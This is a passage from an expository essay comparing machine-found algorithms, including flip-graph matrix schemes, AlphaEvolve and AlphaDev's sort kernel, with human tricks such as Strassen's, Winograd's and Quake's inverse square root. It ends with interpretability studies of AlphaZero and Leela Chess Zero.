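Random walks can also produce tidier schemes. Moosbauer and Poole (2025), in *Flip Graphs with Symmetry and New Matrix Multiplication Schemes*, noticed that many known schemes have symmetries and restricted the walk to symmetric schemes. This makes the graph much smaller but excludes every scheme without the chosen symmetry. The method led to schemes with 93 products for 5 × 5 matrices and 153 for 6 × 6. AlphaTensor's schemes, by contrast, seldom have cyclic symmetry. A reader who prefers Moosbauer and Poole's schemes may be responding to the symmetry that people imposed on the search.

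### From mod-2 arithmetic to ordinary numbers

Most flip-graph searches use mod-2 arithmetic, which allows fewer different factors, so two products are more likely to share one. Researchers use a procedure called lifting to find out whether a result also works for ordinary numbers.

Lifting converts a scheme that works modulo 2 into one that works modulo 4, then 8, 16 and so on. In the first step, each coefficient of 1 may become 1 or 3, which is equivalent to −1 modulo 4, and each 0 may become 0 or 2. The new scheme has to satisfy one equation for every cell in AlphaTensor's table, or 4,096 equations for 4 × 4 matrices.

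Each equation contains products of three coefficients, which usually makes such equations hard to solve. But here every change to a coefficient is a multiple of 2, so the product of two changes is a multiple of 4, which counts as zero modulo 4. This leaves linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly. If they have no solution, no whole-number scheme corresponds to the mod-2 scheme. If they have one, the program continues to 8 and beyond, until it can work out which whole numbers or fractions the remainders represent.

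The earlier two-product formula that works only in mod-2 arithmetic shows how lifting can fail. Its coefficients form a grid with rows 0 1 1, 1 0 1 and 1 1 0. The determinant of a grid is a number calculated from its entries, and it is always zero for a 3 × 3 grid that two products can produce. This grid's determinant is 2, which equals zero modulo 2 but not modulo 4, so no adjustment of the coefficients can make the formula work modulo 4.

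Kauers and Moosbauer found a similar limit in the best-known mod-2 schemes. None of their more than 100,000 schemes with 47 products for 4 × 4 matrices, or their more than 30,000 with 95 products for 5 × 5, could be lifted even to arithmetic modulo 4. This is stronger than the result Fawzi and colleagues proved for AlphaTensor's schemes. They allowed only changes of sign, while lifting also allows a coefficient of 1 to become 5, say, or a 0 to become 2.

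Kauers and Wood (2025), in *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication*, report that most schemes found by mod-2 walks can be lifted. Kauers and Moosbauer could not lift their 60-product schemes for 4 × 4 times 4 × 5, but they lifted some with 62 products. They also lifted a 97-product scheme for 5 × 5 matrices. AlphaTensor's best results in ordinary arithmetic were 63 and 98 products, so the walk also did better in ordinary arithmetic at these two sizes.

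Schemes that cannot be lifted are a problem in large searches because a program that builds new schemes from old ones will produce more of them. Perminov (2026), in *Meta Flip Graph Meets Serendipitous Product*, therefore tests each new mod-2 scheme immediately and keeps only those that lift.

A mod-2 search cannot find a scheme that needs the fraction ½, because twice ½ must equal 1 and in mod-2 arithmetic twice anything is 0. Arithmetic modulo 3 avoids this problem. There, 2 can stand for ½ because 2 × 2 = 4, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. Khoruzhii, Gelß and Pokutta (2025), in *Faster Algorithms for Structured Matrix Multiplication via Flip Graph Search*, used mod-3 arithmetic to find a scheme that multiplies a 3 × 3 skew-symmetric matrix by an ordinary 3 × 3 matrix with 14 products, one fewer than AlphaTensor's 15. AlphaTensor could not have found this scheme, because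 the scheme requires ½ and AlphaTensor's search was limited to whole-number coefficients.

### The meta flip graph and the searches of 2026

A flip graph normally covers matrices of one size. Kauers and Wood joined the graphs for different sizes into a meta flip graph. This lets a program extend a scheme by a row or column, compute the new entries in the textbook way, and look for reductions. It can also go back to a smaller size by setting a row or column to zero.

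Starting from the textbook method for 2 × 2 matrices, they followed 1,245 routes through the matrix sizes and reduced the best known number of products by one for three sizes. They found further improvements by starting from Moosbauer and Poole's symmetric schemes, which another random walk had found, and from schemes by DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Like the 95-product scheme of 2022, the results that started from AlphaEvolve's schemes are not evidence that the walk could have found them alone.

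In another search from scratch, Kauers and Wood joined smaller schemes in every possible way. For multiplying a 3 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 6 matrix, the walk reduced one combination from 58 products to 56 and another from 60 to 54. A person would probably have started from the 58-product scheme and missed the better result, which the program found because it tried all the combinations.

The number of records grew quickly in 2026. *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (2026) reports improvements for 79 sizes, from searches on a laptop, a workstation and a university cluster. On the workstation, the program typically ran for a week at a time and found one to five improvements a day. In June, Perminov reported improvements for 207 sizes, using a laptop and a desktop. His walks started from textbook methods or Moosbauer and Poole's schemes.

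But only about a tenth of Perminov's improvements came directly from the walks. Most came from an algebraic construction that people had devised for combining two schemes. One of his examples uses a scheme with 20 products for 2 × 3 times 3 × 4. If each letter stands for a block, and multiplying two blocks takes 14 products, the usual method needs 20 × 14 = 280. But this scheme contains four pairs of products that each share a left-hand factor. The two products in a pair can be combined by multiplying the shared block by one wider block, which takes 26 products instead of 28. The total falls to 12 × 14 + 4 × 26 = 272.

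Schemes with many shared factors are useful here even when they don't have the fewest products. To multiply a 3 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 13 matrix, Perminov used a scheme with 123 products, although the best has 117. A search that only minimised the number of products would have discarded the scheme he used.

The graphics-chip search by Medley and colleagues makes about 1.25 billion steps a second for 4 × 4 matrices. At that rate, an average run of the slower of their two versions made almost 100 billion steps before it reached 47 products, though many of them may have led back to schemes it had already visited. Such a run covers a small fraction of the space, but far more than any person could examine.

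A walk's success also depends on the program's settings. One setting determines how persistently the program looks for a possible flip before it splits a product instead. At the lowest value, no run reached 47 within its step limit, but at the next value tested, runs took an average of 2.6 seconds. Choosing such a value takes trial and error, and a walk that fails may only need a different one.

Medley and colleagues also found a mod-2 scheme for 7 × 7 matrices with 245 products, three fewer than the previous record. They did not log the settings, random seeds or time for that search, which kept restarting from the best schemes found so far. Anyone can check the scheme, but the search cannot be used to measure how much breadth the record required.

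### AlphaEvolve's two layers

AlphaEvolve (2025) combines a language model with an ordinary numerical search. The model edits a search program, then AlphaEvolve runs the edited program, scores the result, and uses the better versions as starting points for more edits. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls this a "meta-search", because the model changes the search method while the program looks for the scheme.

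The program treats the coefficients of a scheme as adjustable numbers. A 4 × 4 scheme with 48 products has 48 coefficients per product, or 2,304 in total. The program measures how far the scheme is from being correct and changes the coefficients to reduce the error, much as Urania adjusts its mirrors and lasers. Once the error is close to zero, the approximate values have to be replaced with exact ones.

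According to the *Lectures*, AlphaEvolve matched the best known number of products for 38 of 54 sizes and improved it for 14. The most famous result is a scheme that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 48 products. It uses complex numbers, which include i, a square root of −1. This seems a strangely indirect way to multiply ordinary matrices. The strangeness may have come from the language model or from the program it edited.

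Most of it probably came from the program. One edit the *Lectures* mention is replacing gradient descent with a quasi-Newton method, which converges faster. Numerical analysts have used both for decades, and the BFGS method in Urania is quasi-Newton. A programmer could see why such an edit might help, but the 2,304 coefficients are whatever numbers brought the error to zero.

Numerical optimization also produced odd coefficients before language models were involved. Perminov notes that it often yields many fractions, citing work by Smirnov, who used it in 2013 to improve several schemes. So we should expect this kind of search to produce fractions in AlphaEvolve's schemes. The language model may still have influenced the output, for example by changing how the program rounds numbers or which numbers it permits. The final program is a better place to look for an unfamiliar idea than the scheme,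 because its code shows each step.

The complex numbers, the feature that looked most alien, turned out to be unnecessary. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (June 2025) gives a scheme of the same length that uses halves but not i. Kauers and Wood credit Dumas and colleagues with removing i, though not the halves, from AlphaEvolve's schemes. The complex numbers therefore came from one way of writing a 48-product method, which can be rewritten without them.

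The new form is not easy to read either. The same paper lists a scheme in which the second matrix, B, has four rows and seven columns. One product in the scheme multiplies a single entry of A by a combination of 13 entries of B, nine of them halved. Mathematicians produced this version by reworking a known scheme, so human involvement doesn't guarantee a readable result.

A further version, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, followed in March 2026 and aims at smaller rounding errors. Its formula for the total number of operations includes the additions that a count of multiplications leaves out. Each use of the scheme needs 284 additions and similar simple operations, while Strassen's scheme applied twice needs 198. If a program applied each method down to single numbers and every operation counted equally, the 48-product scheme would need fewer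 operations only for matrices with more than about ten billion rows. Someone who counted additions and wanted to multiply matrices of ordinary size would have had no reason to look for it.

Random walks have not matched everything that AlphaEvolve found. For 2 × 4 times 4 × 5, both Kauers and Moosbauer and Arai and colleagues got no lower than 33 products, while AlphaEvolve reached 32. Either the mod-2 walks missed a 32-product scheme, or they could not have found one because every such scheme needs a coefficient of 1/2. Four of AlphaEvolve's 13 new schemes contained halves, and some of these also contained i, so Kauers and Wood searched around them modulo 3 and modulo 5. These searches matched the best known counts in some cases but improved none, and a match found near AlphaEvolve's schemes would not be an independent rediscovery.

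*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a later project with the same two layers, a language model that changes a program and a program that produces the numbers. It concerns the power of N that governs how many operations are needed to multiply very large N × N matrices. People wrote an optimization program that calculates an upper limit for this power, and AlphaEvolve edited the program to make the limit lower. Each run took about five hours on one graphics chip and could start from the best solution its parent program had found. A separate calculation then replaced the approximate numbers with exact fractions and checked the limit.

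### What the language model adds

A test of what the language model contributes would keep the numerical search and remove the model, or replace its edits with random ones. The closest available experiments are on *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same type. Its developers switched off individual components and tested each version on AlphaEvolve's benchmark problems, which include packing circles into a square.

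For 32 circles, only the complete system beat AlphaEvolve's reported result, scoring 2.93956 against 2.93794. For 26 circles, a simple baseline matched the complete system's score but needed more than twice as many evaluations. All these versions used the language model Qwen3-Coder-30B, so the comparison shows that the way a system selects and recombines programs matters, but it doesn't test how much the model matters.

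On the problem of packing 26 circles, CodeEvolve scored 2.63598 with Qwen3-Coder-30B and 2.63597 with Google's Gemini 2.5 models. ThetaEvolve, another system, scored 2.63598 with a much smaller model. We might have expected the scores to differ more if each model had brought its own way of thinking to the problem, so their closeness is a small hint that the models did not. But any successful search will approach the same score when a problem has one best answer, and packing circles is a different task from finding matrix schemes.

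### Small spaces and exact checks

Matrix schemes are unusually well suited to searching without a neural network. The textbook method provides a correct starting point, every flip keeps the scheme correct, and the number of products measures progress. Checking the result is also quick and exact, as it is for small sorting kernels.

These methods would have much less to guide them in searching for a long mathematical proof of the kind a language model writes. A program such as Lean can check the proof if it is in a formal language, but the search usually has no complete proof to start from and no number that falls steadily as it gets closer. Small changes to a correct proof also tend to break it. The results for 4 × 4 and 5 × 5 matrices don't imply that a random walk could find such a proof.

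A fair test would give the same theorem and background results to a search without a language model. If that search succeeded, the proof would no longer be a reason to credit the model with alien concepts. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a small change to the search might be enough to make it succeed. On 5 × 5 matrices, the plain walk saved no multiplications in 100 million steps, but adding two short rules was enough for it to beat AlphaTensor.

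## What people write when given the same objectives

Random walks and enumeration can return odd results without a neural network, but they are still machine searches. If the objective makes the results look unhuman, people who pursue it by hand should write strange programs too. Some programmers write very small programs for pleasure, a hobby called size coding. Justine lists it among her favourite hobbies and has published a 436-byte version of the programming language Lisp.

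### Sorting three values in 15 instructions

AlphaDev's program for sorting three values has 17 instructions. In response, *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) presents a branch-free program with 15. It uses three comparisons to work out where each value belongs, then writes each one there without swapping any.

Let p be 1 if b is smaller than a, and 0 otherwise. In the same way, q records whether c is smaller than b, and r whether c is smaller than a. The program runs as follows:

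1. It loads a, b and c.
2. It compares a with b, which sets the carry to p. It then subtracts a register, i, and the carry from i itself. This leaves −p, whatever i held before.
3. It compares b with c, which sets the carry to q, and adds i and the carry to i. Now i is −2p + q.
4. It compares a with c and repeats the addition, which makes i equal to −4p + 2q + r.
5. It looks up i in a table to find the place for a, and stores a there. It does the same for b and then for c.

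The table holds 24 numbers. Programmers count places from 0, so 0 means first place and 2 means last.

| i | Order of the values | Place for a | Place for b | Place for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | b, a, c | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| −3 | b, c, a | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| −2 | impossible | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| −1 | c, b, a | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | a, b, c | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | impossible | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | a, c, b | 0 | 2 | 1 |
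| 3 | c, a, b | 1 | 2 | 0 |

For the input 3, 1, 2, both p and r are 1 and q is 0, so i is −3. The program puts 3 last, 1 first and 2 in the middle. The 9s are fillers that the program never reads, because no input leads to them. For example, i would be 1 only if a ≤ b, b ≤ c and c < a, which is impossible.

Anyone who saw only the instructions and the 24 numbers would have trouble guessing that they sort anything. Subtracting i from itself is the same step that Massalin's superoptimizer used in its sign program. AlphaDev's kernel, by contrast, is the usual human program with one line missing. (Neri's program has a limitation. The carry ignores signs, so the code as printed would put −1 after 2.)

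His other short program has 14 instructions and is much more ordinary. It puts the first two values in order and compares the larger with the third. If the third is smaller, it swaps those two and goes back to the start. Two passes are always enough. The loop shortens the code without reducing the work the processor does. The processor executes ten instructions when the third value is the largest and 20 in the other four of the six orderings. AlphaDev's program always executes 17.

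### What the two programs refute

Mankowitz and colleagues had written that "no program shorter than 17 instructions exists for sort3", their name for the task. Either of Neri's programs shows that this is false as worded. Neri considered whether they had meant only branch-free programs, but his 15-instruction program is branch-free too.

The proof may still be sound, because it covered a smaller set of programs. AlphaDev worked with a subset of the processor's instructions, and its kernel for three values consists of copies, comparisons and conditional copies. Neri's branch-free program also adds and subtracts with the carry, and it stores values at addresses it calculates as it runs. It also needs the table, which an instruction count leaves out. The loop can read the third value three times, which breaks another of AlphaDev's rules, that a program may read each memory location only once.

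The number of instructions also depends on the processor. Arm processors have an instruction that picks one of two values and puts it in a third register, so a compare-and-swap step doesn't need a preliminary copy like the one AlphaDev removed. Justine gives an Arm version with 13 instructions that still follows the usual three steps.

### A longer program that ran faster

Neri also wrote a plain C++ program with three compare-and-swap steps, though he thinks somebody had very likely written it before. Two common compilers, clang and gcc, turn it into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's program has.

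To compare speeds, he had each program sort 32,768 randomly chosen cases, including ones with equal values. The table gives the times in microseconds, minus the time taken to read through the list of cases.

| Computer and compiler | AlphaDev's program | Neri's plain program | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online service, clang | 196.6 | 185.2 | 1.06 |
| Online service, gcc | 280.0 | 225.5 | 1.24 |
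| AMD Ryzen 7, clang | 78.9 | 73.8 | 1.07 |
| AMD Ryzen 7, gcc | 72.1 | 57.5 | 1.25 |
| Intel i7, clang | 36.6 | 30.9 | 1.18 |
| Intel i7, gcc | 26.9 | 20.9 | 1.29 |

Neri's longer program ran faster than AlphaDev's every time. Part of its lead may come from his test setup, because the compilers could arrange his code freely but had to take AlphaDev's as a fixed block of machine code. Still, the result fits Ullrich and Hack's finding that kernels of equal length can differ widely in speed.

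Justine had a similar experience with a complete sorting routine, which sorted 255 megabytes a second with the new small kernels and 275 without them. The reason people had not published AlphaDev's kernel may therefore have more to do with what they wanted from a program than with how they think.

### How Strassen found his scheme

Strassen counted multiplications, as AlphaTensor does, and his scheme has puzzled readers since 1969. Landsberg writes in *Geometry and the complexity of matrix multiplication* that Strassen found it while trying to prove, by elimination, that no such scheme existed. *The geometry of rank decompositions of matrix multiplication I* (2016) adds that he set out in 1968 to prove the textbook method optimal for matrices of every size, and started with the 2 × 2 case because he expected the proof to be difficult. Grochow and Moore call his elimination "intelligently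 exhaustive", but they cite Landsberg, so these accounts may come from one source.

Lipton (2010) tells another version in *Fast Matrix Products and Other Amazing Results*, a story he says he believes. While working on the proof, Strassen suddenly saw that multiplying 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications would give a faster method for large ones. In this version, he then changed his goal to finding such a scheme and quickly found one.

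Strassen probably found his algorithm while trying and failing to prove a lower bound, but this is not certain. In *Probability, Algorithms and Complexity*, Strassen (2010) says that he had always been "more intrigued by lower complexity bounds than by algorithms", which fits this account, but he does not describe the discovery. According to the introduction to a reprint of *Gaussian Elimination is Not Optimal* (Strassen, 1969), he "may have been" trying to prove a lower bound.

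There is also an unconfirmed report that Strassen worked in mod-2 arithmetic. It does not appear in these accounts, but it would make sense because the number of cases is finite. In mod-2 arithmetic, there are only 15 non-zero combinations of the four entries of A and 15 of the entries of B, which gives 225 possible products and about five trillion ways to choose seven of them. A mathematician could hope to cut that down using symmetry and by ruling out whole groups of cases. In ordinary arithmetic, the coefficients could be any numbers, so it would be impossible to list every case.

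If Landsberg is right, Strassen found the most famous scheme devised by a person through something close to exhaustive enumeration. His formulas would then look strange for much the same reason a chess tablebase does, though he checked far fewer cases and reasoned more about which ones to skip.

Strassen did not explain why the formulas exist, either. He wrote only that "one easily sees" that they are correct. Grochow and Moore list attempts at a better explanation going back to 1971. One, by Michael Clausen, still relied on what they call a "seemingly magical" property of a small multiplication table. In *Strassen's algorithm via orbit flip graphs* (2025), Ikenmeyer and Moosbauer give a short proof that needs only the properties of a group of six symmetries and no calculation. They took the idea from flip-graph searches restricted to symmetric schemes, so a method of machine search helped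 people explain a formula that a person had written 56 years earlier.

### Winograd's 48 multiplications

A year before Strassen's paper, Winograd (1968), in *A New Algorithm for Inner Product*, had already roughly halved the number of multiplications for large matrices. *Winograd Fast Inner Product* sets out his trick for a sum of two products:

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

The right-hand side has three multiplications and the left has two, but a program can reuse the results of two of the three. Since a₁a₂ depends only on a row of A, and b₁b₂ only on a column of B, the program can calculate each of them once for a whole row or column of the answer.

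For 4 × 4 matrices, each of the 16 entries of the answer needs two products like (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁), which makes 32. Each of the four rows of A and four columns of B needs two more, which adds 16. The total is 48, one fewer than Strassen's scheme needs when applied twice.

Multiplying out the brackets in Winograd's method gives b₂a₂, but the answer needs a₂b₂. These are equal for ordinary numbers but usually not for blocks of a larger matrix. *A Brief History of Matrix Product* (2012) explains that this is why Winograd's method, unlike Strassen's, doesn't work when applied repeatedly to blocks. AlphaEvolve's scheme with 48 multiplications does work on blocks. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* criticizes a sentence in AlphaEvolve's paper because it could leave readers thinking that nobody had multiplied 4 × 4 matrices with so few multiplications before.

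Winograd's formula looks at least as odd as AlphaTensor's because it adds entries of A to entries of B. If A holds prices and B holds quantities, it adds a price to a quantity. AlphaTensor could not have found this formula, because the search space people later gave it excludes formulas that add entries of the two matrices together.

### The inverse square root in Quake III

Programmers of 3D games in the 1990s constantly needed to compute 1/√x, and cared more about speed than exactness. The game Quake III contained a short routine for it. *Fast Inverse Square Root* reprints the routine with its original comments, including one programmer's expletive and question mark on the central line.

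The routine depends on how a computer stores numbers that are not whole. The computer writes x as 2ᵉ × (1 + m), where m is at least 0 and less than 1, and stores e + 127 followed by 23 binary digits for m. A program that reads these bits as a whole number gets 2²³ × (e + 127 + m). The base-2 logarithm of x is e + log₂(1 + m), and log₂(1 + m) is always close to m, so the whole number is roughly the logarithm of x, scaled up and shifted.

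For x = 4, the correct answer is 0.5, and the routine works like this:

1. It copies x into y and sets aside half of x, which is 2.
2. It reads the bits of y as a whole number, 1,082,130,432.
3. It halves that number and subtracts the result from 1,597,463,007, which leaves 1,056,397,791. This is the line with the expletive. The logarithm of 1/√x is minus half the logarithm of x, so the line does the hard part of the calculation with one halving and one subtraction. The constant puts the shift right again.
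4. It reads the new bits as an ordinary number, about 0.4831.
5. It multiplies y by 1.5 − 2y², where the 2 is the half of x from the first line. This is one step of Newton's method, a standard way to improve an estimate, and it gives 0.4992.

The code also contains a second Newton step, which the programmers switched off because one was accurate enough.

Most of the constant is easy to explain. Scientific American's *The mathematical mystery inside the legendary ’90s shooter Quake 3* breaks it down as 3/2 × 2²³ × (127 − 0.0450465). The small correction allows for the difference between log₂(1 + m) and m, which runs from 0 to about 0.086, so a value near the middle is reasonable. But it is not obvious why the value is exactly 0.0450465. Chris Lomont later calculated which constant should give the best first estimate and got 1,597,465,647, only 2,640 more than the one in the game.

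People once knew more about the trick than they could have learned from the game's code. *Fast inverse square root* (2019) reproduces a comment in which the mathematician Cleve Moler recalled learning it from code that William Kahan and K. C. Ng had written at Berkeley around 1986, with comments describing the trick. The loss of that description may explain much of the routine's reputation for mystery. The rest comes from the need for speed, since a programmer who wanted clear code would have divided 1 by the square root.

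### Specialists, hindsight and reasons

These examples are memorable because they are strange. They show that people can write unhuman-looking algorithms when they try to minimize instructions, multiplications or time, but not how often people do. The people who wrote them were also specialists, and an ordinary programmer with the same goal might have produced a more conventional algorithm, or none.

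Neri also had the advantage of knowing that AlphaDev had reached 17 instructions, and he could look for tools that it lacked. Strassen, Winograd, Kahan and Ng had no machine result to beat, so their work is better evidence than his that the objective alone can lead people to odd results.

The search space mattered in these cases as well as the objective. Neri's 15-instruction program is strange partly because he used a wider range of instructions. If he had used only copies, comparisons and conditional copies, he could at best have matched AlphaDev. Winograd's formula likewise depends on mixing the entries of the two matrices. Neri and Winograd chose their own search spaces, whereas AlphaDev and AlphaTensor worked in spaces that people had chosen.

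People can also usually explain why their tricks work. Neri printed an equivalent line of C++ beside every instruction. His table makes sense only to someone who knows what `i` stands for. It would also be hard to find by random changes, because a wrong entry in any row the program uses puts a value in the wrong place. AlphaDev produced its kernel without an explanation, and DeepMind's researchers had to work one out.

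This could be a real difference in process, if people find such tricks by understanding them first, or it could be a difference in reporting. AlphaDev has no means of giving reasons, so the absence of reasons is poor evidence that nothing in its network resembles one. People don't always explain their tricks either. Strassen published no reason for his formulas, and the Quake constant still lacks a full explanation. Even a good explanation may come after the discovery. Anyone can check Winograd's identity in a line of algebra, but that doesn't show how he thought of adding a₁ to b₂. To tell which it is, researchers would need notes that programmers made while working towards AlphaDev's objective, and a way to look for comparable reasons inside its network.

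## What has been found inside trained networks

Nobody seems to have published an inspection of AlphaTensor's network, and perhaps not of AlphaDev's or any later discovery system's either. So it remains unknown whether AlphaDev left out the copy instruction for anything like a reason. The nearest evidence comes from networks that play chess or do arithmetic. AlphaZero is the most closely related, since AlphaTensor was based on it. DeepMind's researchers have looked inside AlphaZero's network, but the company has not released it, so outsiders have studied Leela Chess Zero, an open program of the same kind.

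### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether its network still computes concepts that chess players have names for. They expressed each concept as a formula that gives a number for any position. A simple one gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They wrote 116 formulas and took others from Stockfish, whose programmers had put ideas such as king safety into code.

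As a position passes through the network, each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to predict the concept's value. McGrath and colleagues chose the weights using up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested each probe on 30,000 others, without changing AlphaZero's network. They also ran probes on the plain description of the board and on an untrained network. If a probe does much better on the trained network than on either of these, training must have made the concept easier to predict from the activations.

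Many human concepts passed this test. Accuracy often stayed low for about the first 32,000 of the million training steps, then rose quickly. Across the layers, it usually levelled off about halfway through the network. In an earlier version of the study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report that the concepts developed in much the same way when they trained AlphaZero again.

The team also tried to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who would win from the difference between the two sides' counts of each kind of piece. After 128,000 training steps, the weights that fit best were close to the piece values that beginners learn. This is weak evidence against Hassabis's guess that AlphaZero had never adopted such values. An extra queen helps any strong player win, so any strong player's judgements would probably give similar weights, however that player thinks.

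A probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. The match with human concepts is also incomplete. As AlphaZero improved, Stockfish's measure of threats first became easier to read from the network, then harder. When the researchers split the activations into recurring patterns without using any human concepts, they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. If AlphaZero has concepts that people lack, those layers are a natural place to look.

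AlphaZero's choice of first move narrowed during training, while human choices widened over the centuries. The untrained network spread its first move almost evenly over the 20 legal possibilities. After training, its choice was about as uncertain as one between seven equally likely moves. Nearly all recorded human games from 1400 to 1800 begin with the same pawn move, but by the end of the twentieth century the variety in top-level play was equivalent to between three and four equally likely moves. McGrath and colleagues point out that the human records mostly show experts, whereas AlphaZero's include its time as a beginner.

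Separate training runs also led to different openings. In one well-known position, Black has two replies that experts consider equally good, a knight move and a pawn move. Two training runs gave the knight move a probability of about 90 per cent, and two others gave the pawn move nearly as much. The runs had the same objective but started from different random settings, so a strong and puzzling preference can arise by chance.

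### Concepts missing from human games

A second DeepMind study looked for ideas that people had missed. It appeared as a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), and later in a journal, as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). A concept in this study is a list of weights on the activations, most of them zero, and the researchers did not have to name it in advance. They extracted one as follows:

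1. AlphaZero's tree search analyses a position. This gives the line of play it prefers and some worse lines.
2. The researchers record the network's activations at each position along these lines.
3. An optimization program looks for a small set of weights that gives the preferred line a total at least as high as the worse lines at every step.

Suppose three activations are 4, 7 and 1 after the preferred move and 4, 2 and 3 after a worse one. A weight of 1 on the second number and 0 on the others gives totals of 7 and 2, so these weights pick out something that the better line has more of. The real layers have up to 16,384 activations. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the program looks for weights that give the better line a lower total.

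Schut and colleagues chose which layers to search by running positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counting how many independent directions the activations covered for each set. In one late layer, the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games, about 5 per cent more than the 7,857 for the grandmasters' games. The counts for the raw board descriptions were nearly equal, at 728 and 730.

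The researchers started from positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that any concept they found would be one the program had learned late. They then filtered the candidates in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of a concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. It had to learn more than it did from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
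- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each concept's weights from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and again from those in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1 per cent of what was left.

About 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived. The novelty filter measures what appears in grandmasters' games, so a concept they understand but seldom have a chance to use could pass as new.

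### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach some of the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player worked on three or four concepts. For each one, the player tried four puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and then tried new puzzles. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
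|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and their combined result rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Results rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about one time in 18, so chance is an unlikely explanation but can't be ruled out.

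Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (the likely size of chance variation in the average) of 0.12. That standard error is hard to reconcile with their other results, because eight rises and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles would give a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still more than most people would put down to luck, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published standard error suggests.

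Even if the players did improve, they may not have learned these particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that studying AlphaZero's solutions may simply have prompted the players to look for more counterintuitive moves, though they think this is less likely with such experienced players. The test with the early version of AlphaZero included a comparison with random positions, but the test with grandmasters had no equivalent, such as a second group that studied equally surprising moves unrelated to the concepts. Schut and colleagues call their result a proof of concept, which seems about right.

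One of the puzzles gives some idea of what is new. A grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put it on g5, which tempts Black to push a pawn to h6, and then moved it back to e3. The pawn move weakens Black's king, so White can later sacrifice the queen for a knight and a bishop. Without the pawn on h6, the sacrifice loses. Players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but they seldom combine the two for a long-term advantage. The grandmaster who worked on this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

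An idea that a person can pick up from four worked examples does not seem very alien. The players had not used it before, but Strassen's scheme was also unfamiliar until people learned it. The study can't show whether AlphaZero also has concepts that people could never learn, because the filter kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn from examples.

The concepts may also partly reflect how the researchers looked for them. They assumed that a concept is a weighted sum of activations and that one concept explains a whole line of play. Schut and colleagues admit that it is not immediately clear what the puzzles for a single concept have in common. AlphaZero may be using a real idea that has no name, or the weights may mix several ordinary ideas.

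The researchers attribute the difference between AlphaZero and people partly to the objective. AlphaZero learns to play the best move, while a human player also wants to exploit an opponent's tiredness, lack of time or limited skill. The researchers also suggest that people have firm expectations about which ideas suit which positions. AlphaZero puts less weight on material and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other.

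### Looking ahead without a search

AlphaZero's concepts come from a network and a tree search working together, but a network can also play well by itself, choosing a move after a single pass through its layers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's network with the search switched off to find out whether it relies only on rules of thumb about the current position or also works out future moves.

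"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solves and a weaker version does not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. To find the knight move by calculation, a player must first consider the rook's later move to h4.

Leela keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so Jenner and colleagues could interfere with one square at a time. They made a small change to the position, such as adding a piece, that disrupted Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. Then they reran the original position, replacing the activations for one square with those from the altered position. If Leela's choice got worse, that square's original activations must have held information the choice depended on.

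Squares where a piece would land two turns later were especially important. Altering such a square in a middle-to-late layer had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right move from 50 to 13 per cent. Altering the most sensitive of the other squares, excluding the two that were bound to matter, was equivalent to cutting it to about 37 per cent.

The team also found a part of the network that often passes information from the square of the later move back to the square of the immediate one. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number there to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same type, had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50 to 18 per cent. A probe predicted the square of the move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for an untrained network.

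This is better evidence than a probe alone, because changing the activations changed the move. The evidence covers only difficult puzzles that the network solves, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that it does, and that it can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How much it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

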